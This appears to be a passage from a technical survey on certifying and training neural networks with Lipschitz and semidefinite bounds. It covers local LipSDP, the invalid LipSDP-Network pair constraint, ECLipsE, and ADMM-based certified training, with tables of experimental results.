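A bound over all inputs must also allow for the steepest part of the network, even if it lies far from the image in question. In the running example, the global constant is 2, but the output doesn't change near the input (−1, 0), where both neurons are inactive. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, adapted LipSDP to a limited region. They first bound each neuron's pre-activation by linear bound propagation, then use the smallest and largest slopes within that range. For tanh with pre-activations between 1 and 2, the slopes lie between 0.07 and 0.42 instead of between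 0 and 1. Stable ReLU neurons give equalities, as in DeepSDP. The biases affect the program because they help determine the pre-activation ranges.

The slopes and the local Lipschitz bound both depend on ε, so Hashemi and colleagues searched for the largest ε that the bound could certify. For one digit image and a ReLU network with three hidden layers, the local bound was 6.75 and certified pixel changes of up to 0.0589, compared with 14.38 and 0.0277 for the global bound. On random tanh networks, the local bound approached the global one as the region grew.

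Even the local bound limits the change in the network's output between any two inputs in the region, which is more than is needed to certify one image. That certificate only requires a bound on the change between the original image and each other input in the region.

### Coupling two neurons is not always valid

The original paper included a third variant, LipSDP-Network, with an extra multiplier for each pair of neurons. It applied the repeated-activation constraint to differences:

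(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δy₁ − Δy₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0.

For a single input, the corresponding inequality holds for any two neurons with the same activation function, but it can fail for differences between two inputs. For example, if the pre-activation of one ReLU neuron moves from 0 to 1 and that of another from −3 to −1, the pre-activations change by 1 and 2, and the post-activations by 1 and 0. The inequality requires (Δy₁ − Δy₂)(Δz₁ − Δz₂) ≥ (Δz₁ − Δz₂)², but the left side is −1 and the right side is 1.

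The proof fails where it moves each neuron's starting point to the origin. After this shift, a change δ in pre-activation changes the first neuron's output by max(0, δ) and the second's by max(0, δ − 3). Both functions have slopes between 0 and 1, but they are different, and the repeated-activation constraint applies only to two points on the same graph.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, discovered the error and showed how badly it can affect the result. Their example is the network

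tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which closely follows a cosine between −π/2 and π/2 and has a slope of up to about 0.93. Its two neurons always have the same Δy. The coupled inequality then reduces to −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0, which forces the two output changes to be equal and to cancel. LipSDP-Network therefore "proves" that the network is constant, with a Lipschitz bound as close to zero as one likes.

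The constraints on single neurons remain valid, so LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are sound. The multiplier matrix must be diagonal. Pauli and colleagues state LipSDP in this corrected form in their 2024 paper on GroupSort. Xue and colleagues added a footnote to their work on chordal decomposition saying that, in general, only the version without links between neurons certifies a Lipschitz bound. The smaller numbers they obtained by linking nearby neurons are therefore not certified, although the decomposition is still correct. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, still cites the original lemma for the set of permitted multipliers.

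Some links between neurons are valid for differences. Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved that any two ReLUs satisfy

(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + 2Δz₁Δz₂ ≥ 0.

If Δy₁ and Δy₂ have the same sign, so do the output changes, and both terms are non-negative. If the signs differ, Δz₁Δz₂ is at least Δy₁Δy₂, because neither output changes by more than its input. The left side is then at least Δy₁² + Δy₂².

They also described every valid incremental constraint for ReLUs. Two runs of a layer with n neurons amount to one run of a layer with 2n neurons, so their theorem for single inputs applies, with 4ⁿ copositivity conditions instead of 2ⁿ. They tested the complete set on a network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs:

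| Incremental constraints | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons only | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Single neurons and the new pair constraint | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete set | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the complete set closed the gap. This is the ratio when all three neurons are active. The constraints on single neurons already restrict each neuron's slope to between 0 and 1, and no such slopes give this network a larger ratio. The excess in the first row therefore comes entirely from loss in the S-procedure. However, the complete set would require more than a million conditions with ten neurons.

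### Choosing multipliers layer by layer

LipSDP needs one matrix inequality that covers all layers. Besides chordal decomposition, researchers have reduced the work by choosing the multipliers one layer at a time. Start with M₀ = I. For each hidden layer k, choose a diagonal matrix Λ_k and compute

M_k = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

If every M_k is positive definite, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of V M⁻¹ Vᵀ is a Lipschitz bound, where M is the M_k of the last hidden layer and V is the output matrix. The recursion for M_k follows from eliminating the blocks of the LipSDP matrix one at a time with Schur complements.

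*ECLipsE* (2024) chooses each Λ_k by solving a semidefinite program roughly the size of one weight matrix, using the next layer's weights as a guide. Its faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, computes a single multiplier per layer from a formula. For the network with a true constant of 14.1, choosing the multiplier that maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M gives a bound of 71.6. This is better than the product of stretching factors (100.5) but worse than the bound from the best single multiplier (55.5). *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach to local bounds.

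*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's in experiments. It also describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem and keeps its optimal bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that multiplying the stretching factors still scales much further than any of the LipSDP methods.

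### Why joint training is not convex

Training could make a network easier to certify by choosing the weights and multipliers together. The matrix inequality is linear in the multipliers when the weights are fixed. When both are unknown, products such as ΛW make it nonlinear, so the problem is no longer a semidefinite program.

A network with one neuron, v max(0, wx), shows the difficulty. Its Lipschitz constant is |vw|. The weights w = 2, v = ½ give a constant of 1, and so do w = ½, v = 2. Their average, w = v = 1.25, gives about 1.56. The set of networks with a constant of at most 1 is therefore not convex, whatever method one uses to bound the constant. For this network, LipSDP proves a bound of 1 if some λ satisfies

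v² + λ²w² ≤ 2λ.

Fixing λ = 1 leaves the disc v² + w² ≤ 2, which is convex but contains neither of the two networks, because one requires λ = ¼ and the other λ = 4. Each fixed λ allows a different ellipse of weights, and the full set is the union of these ellipses. Fixing the multipliers makes only the certification part convex, because the training loss of a neural network is still not convex.

### Training with fixed multipliers

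In their 2020 paper, Pauli and colleagues hold the multipliers fixed. They first train a network in the usual way and can take the multipliers from LipSDP for that network. A Schur complement then makes the matrix inequality linear in all the weights, including the output layer's. They suggest updating the multipliers during training but did not test this.

The method trains with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), using two copies of the weights. Gradient descent reduces the training loss on one copy, a semidefinite program adjusts the other to lower the Lipschitz bound, and a penalty pulls the two together. A user can also fix the bound in advance. It then holds at every step, but only for the copy that satisfies the matrix inequality, so the finished network has the guarantee only if it uses that copy.

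The experiments compared the method with ordinary training and with training that penalises squared weights. One task was to classify points in the plane, and the other was to recognise digits using a network with a single hidden layer of 50 tanh neurons.

| Task | Training | Accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Ordinary | 88.7% | 242 | 13 s |
| Points | Weight penalty | 86.1% | 69.5 | 17 s |
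| Points | Lipschitz penalty | 90.6% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| Digits | Ordinary | 96.7% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Digits | Weight penalty | 90.6% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Digits | Lipschitz penalty | 96.5% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On the digits, the Lipschitz bound fell by a factor of 11 while accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. Training took about 45 times as long, even with the images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The robustness test used random noise, so it does not show how much the certified radii improved. A smaller Lipschitz constant increases those radii only if the margins shrink by a smaller factor than the constant does.

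### Training against a bound on a whole region

*Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds* (Soletskyi and Dalrymple, 2024) trains with the 2018 relaxation instead of a Lipschitz bound, using a perturbation set large enough to contain an entire class. The Adversarial Spheres data consist of points on two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. The network should output a negative value on the inner sphere and a positive value on the outer sphere. Ordinary training can reach very high accuracy on this task, but an attack still finds misclassified points on the inner sphere.

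To be safe, the network's output must be at most zero throughout the ball of radius 1. Training minimises the classification loss over the weights and multipliers, subject to d ≤ 0 and R ⪰ 0. The remainder matrix R again contains products of weights and multipliers, so the problem is not convex. Soletskyi and Dalrymple also use ADMM. They alternate between solving linear equations to update the multipliers and removing negative eigenvalues to compute a nearby positive semidefinite matrix. Once R is close enough to that matrix, they take one gradient step on the weights and start again. If the tolerance is too large, the bound used in training drifts from the true semidefinite bound and the network can be unsafe, so they recompute the bound with a standard solver after training.

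The networks had two hidden layers, each with three times as many neurons as inputs. The table gives a selection of the results.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Training | Semidefinite verification | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.8% | 35 s | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 96.9% | 48 s | 2.4 s | 7,484 s |
| 20 | 93.0% | 206 s | 10.4 s | timed out |
| 40 | 91.8% | 1,209 s | 163 s | timed out |

Every network in the table provably classifies the whole inner sphere correctly, so all its errors are on the outer sphere. With 40 inputs and equally common classes, the network therefore misclassifies about 16% of the outer points. The comparison with α,β-CROWN favours the semidefinite program, because training selected weights for which that program gives a good bound. The comparison also predates SDP-CROWN and affine-image propagation, which made bound propagation much tighter on balls.

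The method cannot give a similar guarantee for the outer sphere. In the vector form of the relaxation, we can start from a real run of the network at any point inside the sphere and lengthen the input vectors in a new direction perpendicular to all the others, until their squared lengths add up to 1.3², as they would for a point on the sphere. This leaves the activations and all the ReLU constraints unchanged. Any bound the relaxation proves for the sphere therefore also holds for the ball it encloses, so guaranteeing a positive output on the outer sphere would require a positive output on the inner sphere too.

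When Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the spheres with the surfaces of boxes, accuracy was 98.6% with two inputs but only 61.7% with five. They suspect the bound is too loose on boxes to guide training. Their analysis of wide random networks supports this, because as the number of inputs n_x grows, the semidefinite bound stays limited on a ball of fixed radius but can grow as √n_x on a box.

They also argue that linear bounds grow in proportion to n_x on both shapes. For balls, this overstates the linear bounds' disadvantage, because the proof encloses the ball in a box before computing the neurons' ranges. If the ranges are computed from the ball itself, the linear bound for one hidden layer grows only as √n_x, which is still faster than the semidefinite bound.
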